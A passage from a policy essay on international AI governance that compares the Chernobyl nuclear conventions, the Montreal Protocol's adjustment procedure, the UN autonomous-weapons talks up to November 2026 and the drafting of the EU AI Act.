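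The guidelines also did not settle the hardest dispute, which was whether states must report accidents with nuclear weapons. India, Argentina, France, Greece, Iran, Japan and Spain wanted the duty to cover every kind of nuclear accident. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, and Iran had threatened to block the consensus. The chairman, the Dutch ambassador L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, consulted both sides and proposed a short article under which states "may" report other accidents. Everyone accepted it, and several nuclear powers promised to report such accidents voluntarily.

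Other gaps were due to haste as well as disagreement. A state has to give warning only if the release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, and the text does not define that phrase. The country with the accident therefore makes the first judgement about whether the release meets that test, which is awkward in a treaty prompted by Soviet silence. Switzerland wanted a more objective trigger that would require a government to warn others whenever it took measures to protect its own population from radiation, and the Netherlands favoured something similar. Canada and Portugal asked for a definition, but the experts sent the drafts forward without one.

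Neither convention dealt with the safety of reactors. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, eight years after the accident. They had long treated reactor safety as a domestic matter, because a power plant, unlike an aircraft or a ship, stays in one country. Even then they agreed on general principles rather than detailed standards, and the convention's preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), calls it an "incentive Convention".

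An AI accident could well have the same uneven effect. Governments might agree within months to report serious incidents and help each other respond. Agreeing on limits to how companies train their models would probably take far longer, because those limits would affect domestic industry and national security much more directly.

### The case for drafting before an AI crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible at present. The United States and China put national advantage first, middle powers want access to the technology, and companies have far more money and expertise than regulators. A serious crisis could change this by making inaction a worse option than cooperation. The paper stresses that a crisis is not desirable and calls its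 own approach second-best.

Their main proposal is to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties. States would agree in advance on the scope, the main obligations, the vocabulary and, in general terms, how to manage compliance. The rest would come in modules, for example on biological weapons or financial markets, and negotiators could choose the ones that fit the emergency. Governments could postpone the most divisive questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, until they decided whether to bring the treaty into force.

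They also want crisis mandates that would give national AI safety institutes, which mostly test models and advise, formal powers to respond to an emergency. Governments would define beforehand what would trigger these powers and keep them under judicial and democratic control. Middle powers could offer neutral venues, swing votes in multilateral meetings and control over parts of the supply chain.

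The policy writer Leicht reaches a similar conclusion in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* but is more sceptical of large designs. He expects many small openings rather than one big one, and he thinks heads of government will settle the terms in late-night meetings with hastily assembled advisers. He therefore wants narrow proposals prepared in advance, written in the language of whichever field the crisis affects and useful even if leaders adopt only a part. A long treaty drafted now might also become politically outdated, since governments' interests shift as they learn more about AI.

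The Chernobyl conventions support Leicht's preference for narrow texts. The experts produced two short agreements, one on warning and one on help, and left out reactor design and compensation for victims. The conventions also fit the Chatham House view that crises mostly empower existing institutions, since the IAEA provided the staff, the first drafts and the meeting place. AI has no comparable agency with nearly all the important states as members.

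Middle powers could do much of the preparation, but Leicht doubts that they are ready. He thinks their governments know less about AI than the US and Chinese governments do, and have little leverage over either. He suggests that experts focus on informing countries that often host or mediate talks, such as Switzerland and Qatar.

### Objections to waiting for a shock

The first serious AI crisis might be impossible to undo. Chernobyl contaminated a large area, but it involved one reactor, and emergency crews eventually contained it. Governments could then make rules for the next accident. Wilkinson and colleagues count loss of control over an AI system among the crises that might lead to agreement, but a treaty would come too late if nobody could regain control. It could also come too late if thieves copied a dangerous model's files, or if someone used a model to create a pathogen that spread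 worldwide.

A shock can also be too small to produce a treaty. Three Mile Island released little radiation and harmed no neighbouring country, and it led only to guidelines. Governments accepted a treaty only after a much worse accident. The crisis-first plan therefore depends on a disaster that is bad enough to change policy, is mild enough to recover from, and comes before an irreversible one.

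A simple calculation helps to separate what preparation can and cannot do. Let p be the chance that the first serious shock is irreversible, and q the chance that a recoverable shock leads to an adequate agreement. The plan then succeeds with probability

(1 − p) × q

Suppose p is 10%. If having drafts ready raises q from 20% to 60%, the chance of success rises from 18% to 54%. Drafting cannot raise that chance above 90%, because it does not reduce p. Only measures taken before the shock can reduce p. These numbers are invented, and people who study AI risk disagree widely about p.

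A recoverable shock may not produce agreement either. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry computer attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The crash led to stronger international rules for banks, while WannaCry led mostly to national reforms. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few binding international duties, which they attribute partly to disputes over the origin of the virus and distrust of experts. They conclude that agreement is most likely when a crisis has a clear cause, hurts all the major powers equally and falls in a field with trusted experts and working institutions.

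Three chosen cases cannot show how often crises lead to good rules, but the conditions are plausible and discouraging for AI. If a model developed in one country caused damage in another, the two governments could easily disagree about whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack.

Treaties written in a crisis can also be bad. Leicht himself cites the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators pushed expert advice aside and imposed terms on Germany that destabilised Europe. The 1986 notification convention did no such harm, but it lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Drafting in advance should reduce the risk of careless wording, but it does less to prevent bad bargains, since leaders under pressure can delete the clauses they dislike.

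A weak treaty can be hard to strengthen later, even after another disaster. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to set stricter aims for designing new plants and upgrading old ones. In 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The amendment would have needed a new round of ratifications, which the ozone negotiators had found a way to avoid in their own treaty.

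### From the Vienna framework to the Montreal limits

Ozone in the upper atmosphere shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would destroy this ozone. Treaty talks began in Stockholm in January 1982 under the UN Environment Programme.

Finland, Norway and Sweden supplied an early draft of a convention, and in 1983 they proposed adding controls on CFCs. The next year they formed the Toronto Group with Canada, Switzerland and the United States. The group wanted a ban on most CFC spray cans. The European Community, whose chemical companies were major producers, preferred a cap on production capacity. Both positions suited their supporters, because Canada, Norway, Sweden and the United States had already restricted the sprays, while European producers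 had spare capacity and could have increased output for years under the cap.

Neither side gave way, so in March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention without any limits. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. Its members promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take appropriate measures. The Nordic states and Canada did not get the controls they wanted, but the conference passed a resolution calling for talks on a protocol, with 1987 as the target date.

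Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits. Formal talks on a protocol opened that December under an Austrian chairman, Winfried Lang, and ended in Montreal on 16 September 1987, just over nine months later. The United States pushed hardest for deep cuts, so the middle powers succeeded in large part because they had a great power on their side.

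The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. It took effect on 1 January 1989, once at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. That condition ensured the treaty would cover most of the problem without giving any named state a veto, whereas the nuclear test ban treaty gives one to each of the 44 states it lists.

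Scientists had not yet proved what caused the Antarctic ozone loss when negotiators met in Montreal. Governments could accept halving CFCs as a first step because they had also agreed on how to revise that target.

### How the adjustment procedure works

The Montreal Protocol has an adjustment procedure that lets the parties tighten existing limits without a new ratification. Panels of experts review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years. A party can then use their reports to propose a change in how much of a listed chemical countries may produce or consume, and by when. The secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it.

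The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. The 1987 text also required this majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so that many small consumers could not impose cuts on the largest ones. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced that condition with a requirement for separate majorities among the developing countries voting and among the other countries voting.

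Suppose 30 developing countries and 15 industrial ones vote. The developing countries make up two-thirds of the total, but they still need the support of at least eight industrial countries. The industrial countries need at least 16 developing ones, which would give them 31 votes if all 15 industrial countries agreed, one more than the 30 needed.

The UN Secretary-General then notifies the parties. Six months later, or on another date the parties choose, the change binds all of them, including any that voted against it. A state that objects can leave the protocol, but only after it has been subject to the limits for four years, and it must give a year's notice.

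Adding a new chemical or a new kind of duty requires an amendment. The parties can adopt one by a two-thirds vote, but it binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016, for example, they agreed in Kigali to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming chemicals that had replaced CFCs. The Chatham House paper cites Kigali as a success for drafting in advance, because a US-led text was ready years earlier. The United States, Canada and Mexico had proposed that text in 2009, seven years before the parties reached agreement. The amendment took effect in 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

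For example, the parties used adjustments to tighten the limit on the main CFCs in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table shows how much an industrial country could consume if it had consumed 100 tonnes in 1986, the base year. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports.

| Year | 1987 text | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
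| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, 1995–2000 | 405 | 145 | 25 |

The two decisions cut the permitted total by about 94%, apart from small exemptions for essential uses. Developing countries had later deadlines. The London adjustment became binding in March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting, and the Copenhagen adjustment in September 1993, after ten months. An amendment agreed at the London meeting covered further chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride. It took effect more than two years later and applied only to the parties that had ratified it.

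The parties have made all their adjustments by consensus and have never put one to a vote. The option of voting may still have mattered, because a lone objector knew that it could not block the others indefinitely. Industry also made agreement much easier, because chemical companies found substitutes faster than governments had expected and some stood to profit from selling them.

### What an AI treaty could adjust

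An AI treaty could use the same division between adjustments and amendments. The text would set the basic duties, such as testing powerful models before release and reporting serious incidents. The parties could adjust the compute threshold above which a model needs testing, the list of required tests, the reporting deadline and the security standards for model files. A new kind of duty, such as admitting foreign inspectors or pausing development, would still need ratification.

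Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes a similar system in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. Technical and political bodies would regularly review and strengthen common thresholds, incident reporting and evaluation standards. She would combine the approach of the 2015 climate agreement, in which each state sets its own targets, with independent verification. She does not explain how the bodies would bind a state that rejected a stricter standard, the problem the Montreal procedure solves.

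That procedure would be slow for AI. The six months' notice and the six months before a decision takes effect add up to a year. In that time, each of the two main American developers would replace its best model four or five times, and time horizons would grow eightfold if they kept doubling every four months. Negotiators could shorten both periods, though governments need some time to consult their experts and change their regulations.

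Another solution is to make the limits tighten automatically. Suppose a treaty requires testing for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. To keep covering equally capable models, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. The treaty could include that schedule and let the parties vote to stop it, so the stricter limit would apply if they failed to act. The 1987 Montreal Protocol did this with its last reduction, which would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

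Rivals have good reasons to refuse such a vote. A country outvoted on AI might have to hold back a technology it considers vital to its defence, while one outvoted on CFCs only had to buy different refrigerants. A country might also suspect that others had chosen a threshold to catch its own models and spare a competitor's. In the NPT, the nuclear powers guarded against being outvoted by giving themselves each a veto over amendments.

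American law could be another obstacle. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the Montreal parties' later decisions on exemptions for a pesticide were not binding law in the United States, and it questioned whether the Constitution allows an international body to make such law. The case did not concern the adjustment procedure, but senators would probably raise the same doubts about an AI treaty whose limits foreign governments could tighten.

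Weighted voting would not easily solve the problem. If a decision needed the support of states with most of the world's AI computing power, the United States might be able to block it alone. A double majority would give the United States and China a veto each, because with only two leading states, a majority of them means both. Middle powers might accept this to get both countries into the treaty, but they could then never tighten a limit if either objected.

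A narrower procedure might be acceptable to both. The treaty could limit how far a single vote can move a threshold, or let an outvoted state opt out of that change if it publishes its reasons. It could also allow majority votes only on testing methods and reporting forms, and require consensus for anything that restricts development. Middle powers would have most influence over testing methods and reporting forms, where a convincing technical proposal matters more than how many chips a country owns.

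## Autonomous weapons talks at the United Nations, 2013 to 2026

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have lasted longer than any other negotiation on an AI-related technology. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss these weapons. The CCW works by consensus, and supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans had left it to negotiate those treaties elsewhere. Thirteen years later, in November 2026, the members agreed to write an instrument by 2028 but put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

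### From informal talks to a draft

The CCW is a framework convention with 128 members and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Members adopted the most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, in 2003.

Members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, totalling 14 days. They then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member can attend. The group had to cancel its first session, planned for August 2017, because several states, including Brazil, had not paid their dues. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drawn up, none of which prohibited anything. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (the law on how wars may be fought) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans cannot transfer accountability to machines.

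CCW members hold a review conference every five years. At the December 2021 conference, many states wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but the United States preferred a voluntary code of conduct and Russia saw no need for new law. The members agreed only to meet for ten more days in 2022. When the group next met, in March 2022, Russia refused to accept the agenda and the session had to continue informally.

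Austria and its allies took the subject of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on them by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution passed in 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York in May 2025. The United States voted for both resolutions.

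Meanwhile, in November 2023, CCW members had given the expert group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the research arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, describes how the Dutch chair proposed a single "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view.

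The group was due to finish the elements in September 2026. On the last day of the session, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted they would reach agreement. The group did reach agreement, but only after American and Russian delegates had removed or weakened many widely supported provisions.

The most detailed account of the resulting report is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the UN documents. The report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. It excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the report, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types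 of target and the area and duration of an attack, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

These measures are more specific than the 2019 principles, although those principles already included the statement that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, pointed out that the experts had not agreed on any prohibitions. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but was dropped from the final text.

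### Four timetables for the next stage

With the elements finished, the review conference of November 2026 had to decide what the group should do next. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a sixth protocol within a year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) sets out their plan, which provided for 25 days of talks over three sessions in 2027 and left the prohibitions to the negotiators. The seven countries argued that governments should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of discussing them again.

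Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference committee responsible for the mandate, circulated a second plan on 23 October. It also aimed for a protocol but gave negotiators more time, until 2028. On 4 November, the United States submitted a third plan for a non-binding instrument.

| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
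| Peru | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American paper argued that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when militaries use them well, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

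The first point is generally good, but the American timetable removed most of the advantage. The CCW's last two new protocols, on blinding lasers and unexploded munitions, each entered into force about three years after adoption. A protocol adopted in late 2027, as the seven countries wanted, might therefore have begun to bind its first members in late 2030, only a year after the first version of the American text could have appeared. The United States also wanted the whole process to take five years, which suggests that speed was not its main concern.

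### The conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and almost failed to start because Russia objected to the custom of letting observer organisations speak during debates. Its main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and regularly used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and their session to end as soon as any member complained. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda for the same reason.

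The United States and the United Kingdom both criticised the Russian conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty did not act together on everything. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how the dispute disrupted the opening day. The conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but it went on to discuss the mandate.

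A clear majority supported Peru's draft at first. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to it over the last two days. Løvold edits a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and bases part of his account on what delegates told him in the corridors.

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the draft were in brackets. On Friday afternoon a new version proposed a "framework protocol", a term that apparently nobody could explain, since the CCW is already a framework. As supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions during the night, the framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption.

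In the text as it stood at about 2 a.m., the group was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would let him accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

Under the adopted mandate, the group must draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. It will examine how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states follow that law, and whether the law needs further development. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. In 2027 the group will meet for ten days, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The UN estimated that ten days of meetings would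 cost $348,700, and members agreed to pay for one additional full-time official.

The group will meet for 20 days over two years. The seven countries wanted more days than that in a single year. Twenty days could be enough, since the final talks on the mine ban were shorter, but the governments in those talks had already agreed that they wanted a ban.

### How many states want a treaty

Reports on the talks give several different numbers of supporting states, and the numbers measure different things.

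| Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 163 | A resolution in a General Assembly committee on 29 October 2026 that called on the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument" |
| 130 | A new treaty, according to a running tally of governments' public positions |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or at least negotiations on one, halfway through the review conference |
| More than 70 | The expert group's draft elements as a basis for negotiations |
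| About 12 | A one-year deadline |

The largest figure is the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because an instrument can be non-binding and a vote in New York does not commit a state to a position in Geneva. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, and nine states, including China, abstained. These results come from the Japanese article and Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

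The figure of 98 is more useful because the campaign Stop Killer Robots compiled it during the conference. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes all of them as supporters. Jurist, a legal news service, describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. Probably far fewer than 98 would insist on a treaty, and only about a dozen wanted one within a year.

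### Progress or failure

The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, presented the outcome as progress. The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

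Campaigners harshly criticised the mandate. Stop Killer Robots called it watered down, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed to a fourteenth year of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but was somewhat encouraged that a large majority had asked for one.

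The president's view has some merit. In 2023 the group could only collect elements for a possible instrument, but now it must write the instrument, and in two years instead of three. The United States also failed to get an explicitly non-binding mandate that ran until 2031. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, since Switzerland was presiding over the conference and the campaigners were trying to persuade governments to negotiate elsewhere.

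But the most important decision is still to come, and Russia or the United States can block it in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Even if members adopted a protocol in November 2028, judging by past experience it would enter into force in about late 2031, eighteen years after they first agreed to discuss the subject. Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject any mandate that didn't specify an outcome. The states that wanted a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway, presumably because the expert group would otherwise have lapsed with nothing to replace it.

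### What happened to the weapons meanwhile

Some weapons already fitted the description before the talks began. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source, without an operator choosing the individual radar. Such weapons attacked a narrow class of easily recognised objects. Since 2013, cheap cameras and image-recognition software have made it possible to build small drones that search for vehicles or people.

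In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to their operator. It did not establish that they had done so on that occasion, or that they had killed anyone.

The evidence from Ukraine is stronger. In October 2023 New Scientist reported, citing the Ukrainian developer, that Saker Scout drones had found and attacked Russian targets on a small scale without human oversight. By August 2026 the press had reported civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says that, according to activists, militaries have in some instances used drones that can strike independently, but that there has been no widespread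 rollout.

Israel has attracted much attention for using AI software in Gaza that suggests targets, which people then approve. If a person really chooses each target and the time of the attack, the weapon falls outside the expert group's description, even if the approval is hurried. A treaty that followed the description closely could therefore miss one of the main ways armies already use AI.

### Why the talks took so long

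Under the CCW's practice, an agreement can go no further than its most reluctant member will accept. Suppose members rank the possible mandates from weakest to strongest, and m₁ to m₁₂₈ stand for the strongest mandate that each of the 128 would accept. Consensus cannot produce anything stronger than

min(m₁, m₂, …, m₁₂₈)

Under a two-thirds rule, the votes of 86 CCW members would have been enough to start treaty negotiations. If the campaign's 98 states are all members and had voted in line with their stated positions, the vote would have passed with 12 to spare. Under consensus, persuading another 20 states to support a treaty would not have started negotiations unless Russia and the United States were among them. The resolutions and joint statements that middle powers use to build support are therefore of limited use in this forum.

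The states that wanted a treaty could also have used the rule to reject a weak mandate. But they had more to lose than Russia if the talks failed completely, and they gave way first, as Fearon's model would predict.

The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the CCW adopted its protocols on blinding lasers in 1995 and on unexploded munitions in 2003 under the same rule. The laser protocol banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus has shifted from an aspiration to a condition for doing anything. She may be right, but the rule causes the most trouble when a powerful state has a strong reason to object.

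Russia is fighting a war in which drones are central, and the United States wants to be free to develop autonomous weapons. Both say that existing law is sufficient. They resisted binding rules in 2021 and again in 2026, although much else had changed. The United States has also hardened its position. It voted for the General Assembly resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against the committee's resolution in October 2026.

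Disputes over definitions took up time, but many were also about national interests. In 2018 China proposed that the term "autonomous weapons" should cover only weapons that nobody can stop once launched and that can learn and extend their own abilities, among other conditions. British military doctrine at the time required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent". Hardly any real weapon met either definition, so a ban based on them would have restricted the two countries very little.

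Technical change explains little of the delay. In November 2012, a year before the talks began, a Pentagon directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The expert group's 2026 description is very similar. Image recognition improved enormously in between, but new models did not make the definition obsolete because it concerns what a human decides, not how the software works.

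New technology added some matters to the agenda, such as bias in AI models, that diplomats needed time to learn about. It may also have made agreement harder, because more armies now own or want autonomous weapons and would have to give something up. At the November conference, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." He was right, but Russia would still have had its veto if technology had moved more slowly.

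Moving the talks to another forum would avoid the veto, but states would still have the interests that lead them to use it. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition bans. Middle powers disagree about this. In 2024 Japan told the UN that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that states with advanced technology needed to take part. Its caution is understandable, since a treaty without China, North Korea and Russia would restrict Japan but not those neighbours.

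If the group produces a good text by 2028 and one or two states block it, the 2026 mandate leaves the treaty's supporters free to take that text to a vote, as Australia did with the nuclear test ban in 1996. So far they have only a set of agreed elements, which lacks the prohibitions. The seven countries could spend the next two years writing them, so that they have a complete draft if the talks fail.

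### The military AI summits

The UN talks cover only weapons, but armies also use AI for intelligence, planning and logistics. In 2023 the Netherlands started a separate series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). South Korea hosted the second in 2024, with Singapore as a partner, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in early 2026. Each summit ended with a non-binding document on matters such as complying with the laws of war. Each government decides for itself whether to endorse the document, so none can block the others.

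This made the summits much quicker than the CCW. About 60 countries endorsed the first document in 2023 and about the same number endorsed the second the following year. In A Coruña only 35 did. The United States and China did not endorse it, and both sent substantially smaller delegations than in 2024, according to Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. (The two countries had affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did so bilaterally.)

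The absence of the United States and China explains very little of the fall in endorsements. China had not endorsed the 2024 document either, so smaller states must account for most of the 25 or so missing endorsements. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that governments unsure of their future relations with the United States hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. If they are right, a great power can weaken a voluntary agreement among other states by losing interest in it, even without a veto.

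They nevertheless advise middle powers to continue the summits and not to worry too much about whether the United States and China take part. They argue that most armies want to know how to use AI safely, and that countries could share practical experience and help each other build expertise without either great power. They also worry that the UN negotiations will lose touch with what armies are doing. Their plan is realistic for testing, training and procurement, where a country benefits from better practice even if its rivals do nothing. It helps much less with the question that has held up the CCW, because an army that gives up a useful weapon wants to know that its enemies have given it up too.

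## The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention on AI

While the weapons talks in Geneva continued, European governments finished two binding texts on civilian AI. The EU AI Act is a law that binds companies directly and needed no ratification. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it, and the European Parliament and the member governments amended and adopted it. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty written at the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, and it binds only the parties that ratify it.

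The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention were both still in draft when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so they show how a sudden advance in AI affects negotiations already under way.

| Date | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | | Preparatory committee created |
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | |
| June 2022 | | First draft |
| November 2022 | | EU governments authorise the Commission to negotiate |
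| December 2022 | Governments agree on their position | |
| June 2023 | Parliament agrees on its position | |
| July 2023 | | New draft drops direct rules on companies |
| December 2023 | Political deal | |
| March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act | Negotiators finish the text |
| May 2024 | Governments approve the Act | Adoption |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | |
| September 2024 | | Opening for signature |
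| May 2026 | | EU ratifies |
| July 2026 | Amendments delay some rules | |

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses and set requirements on data, documentation and human oversight for systems with "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. The proposal did not mention general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

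EU governments noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their talks, suggested leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act unless someone adapted them to a regulated use. France took over as chair in 2022 and proposed some duties for the developers of general-purpose systems. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to these systems and left the Commission to work out how.

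The Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of what it called foundation models to assess and reduce risks before release, and to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had used for training. By October, the two sides' negotiators were moving towards a system with extra duties for the most powerful models.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves. They proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. Mistral was founded in April 2023, so France was defending an interest that had not existed when the Commission wrote its proposal.

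France, Germany and Italy needed only one more state to block the Act. Blocking an EU law of this kind takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have about 47%.

The three governments settled for concessions in the deal of 8 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The governments obtained lighter duties for some openly released models, and companies can use codes of practice to show that they comply.

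### Whether early compromises lose their worth

Leicht, who doubts that governments can agree on international AI rules before a crisis, uses the Act as an example of how interests change during negotiations. In his account, the Act began as consumer market regulation and became a matter of economic policy with some security implications, while AI grew from a marginal issue into one that could affect elections. He says decisions therefore moved from technical advisers to ministers and heads of government, who had little reason to trust bargains that others had made with different priorities.

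Leicht expects the same in any treaty negotiation on AI. He argues that talks that start with deepfakes, copyright or jobs and end with misuse and strategic power will not go smoothly. Governments also cannot easily prepare for the change. If they send security officials and the effects on jobs become urgent first, they have to start again. If they wait until everyone understands AI, they may be too late.

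The events of November 2023 fit this account well, since three large governments reopened a nearly settled question for the sake of industrial policy. Within a year, negotiators had also replaced the December 2022 compromise on general-purpose systems with a new chapter.

Most of the rest survived. The final Act still bans some uses and sets stricter duties for high-risk uses and lighter ones for other systems, much as the Commission proposed in 2021. Governments did widen the exemption for military AI to cover national security, but they did so because EU treaties leave that area to member states, and they had raised the point before ChatGPT. The early compromises failed mainly where the technology had changed, a narrower effect than Leicht describes.

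The Act passed 37 months after the Commission proposed it. EU procedure helped because no single government had a veto, and the European elections of June 2024 gave negotiators a deadline. They also knew that without a common law, companies might face 27 national ones. A treaty negotiation has none of these advantages by default, although the mine ban coalition gave itself voting rules and a deadline. The Act's passage therefore shows that talks can survive a shift in interests, but it is weak evidence that talks under a consensus rule would survive one.

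The EU's market also gave its members influence over companies based elsewhere. The Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. Countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands could therefore help set rules for American models, which neither could have done effectively alone.

### The delays of 2026

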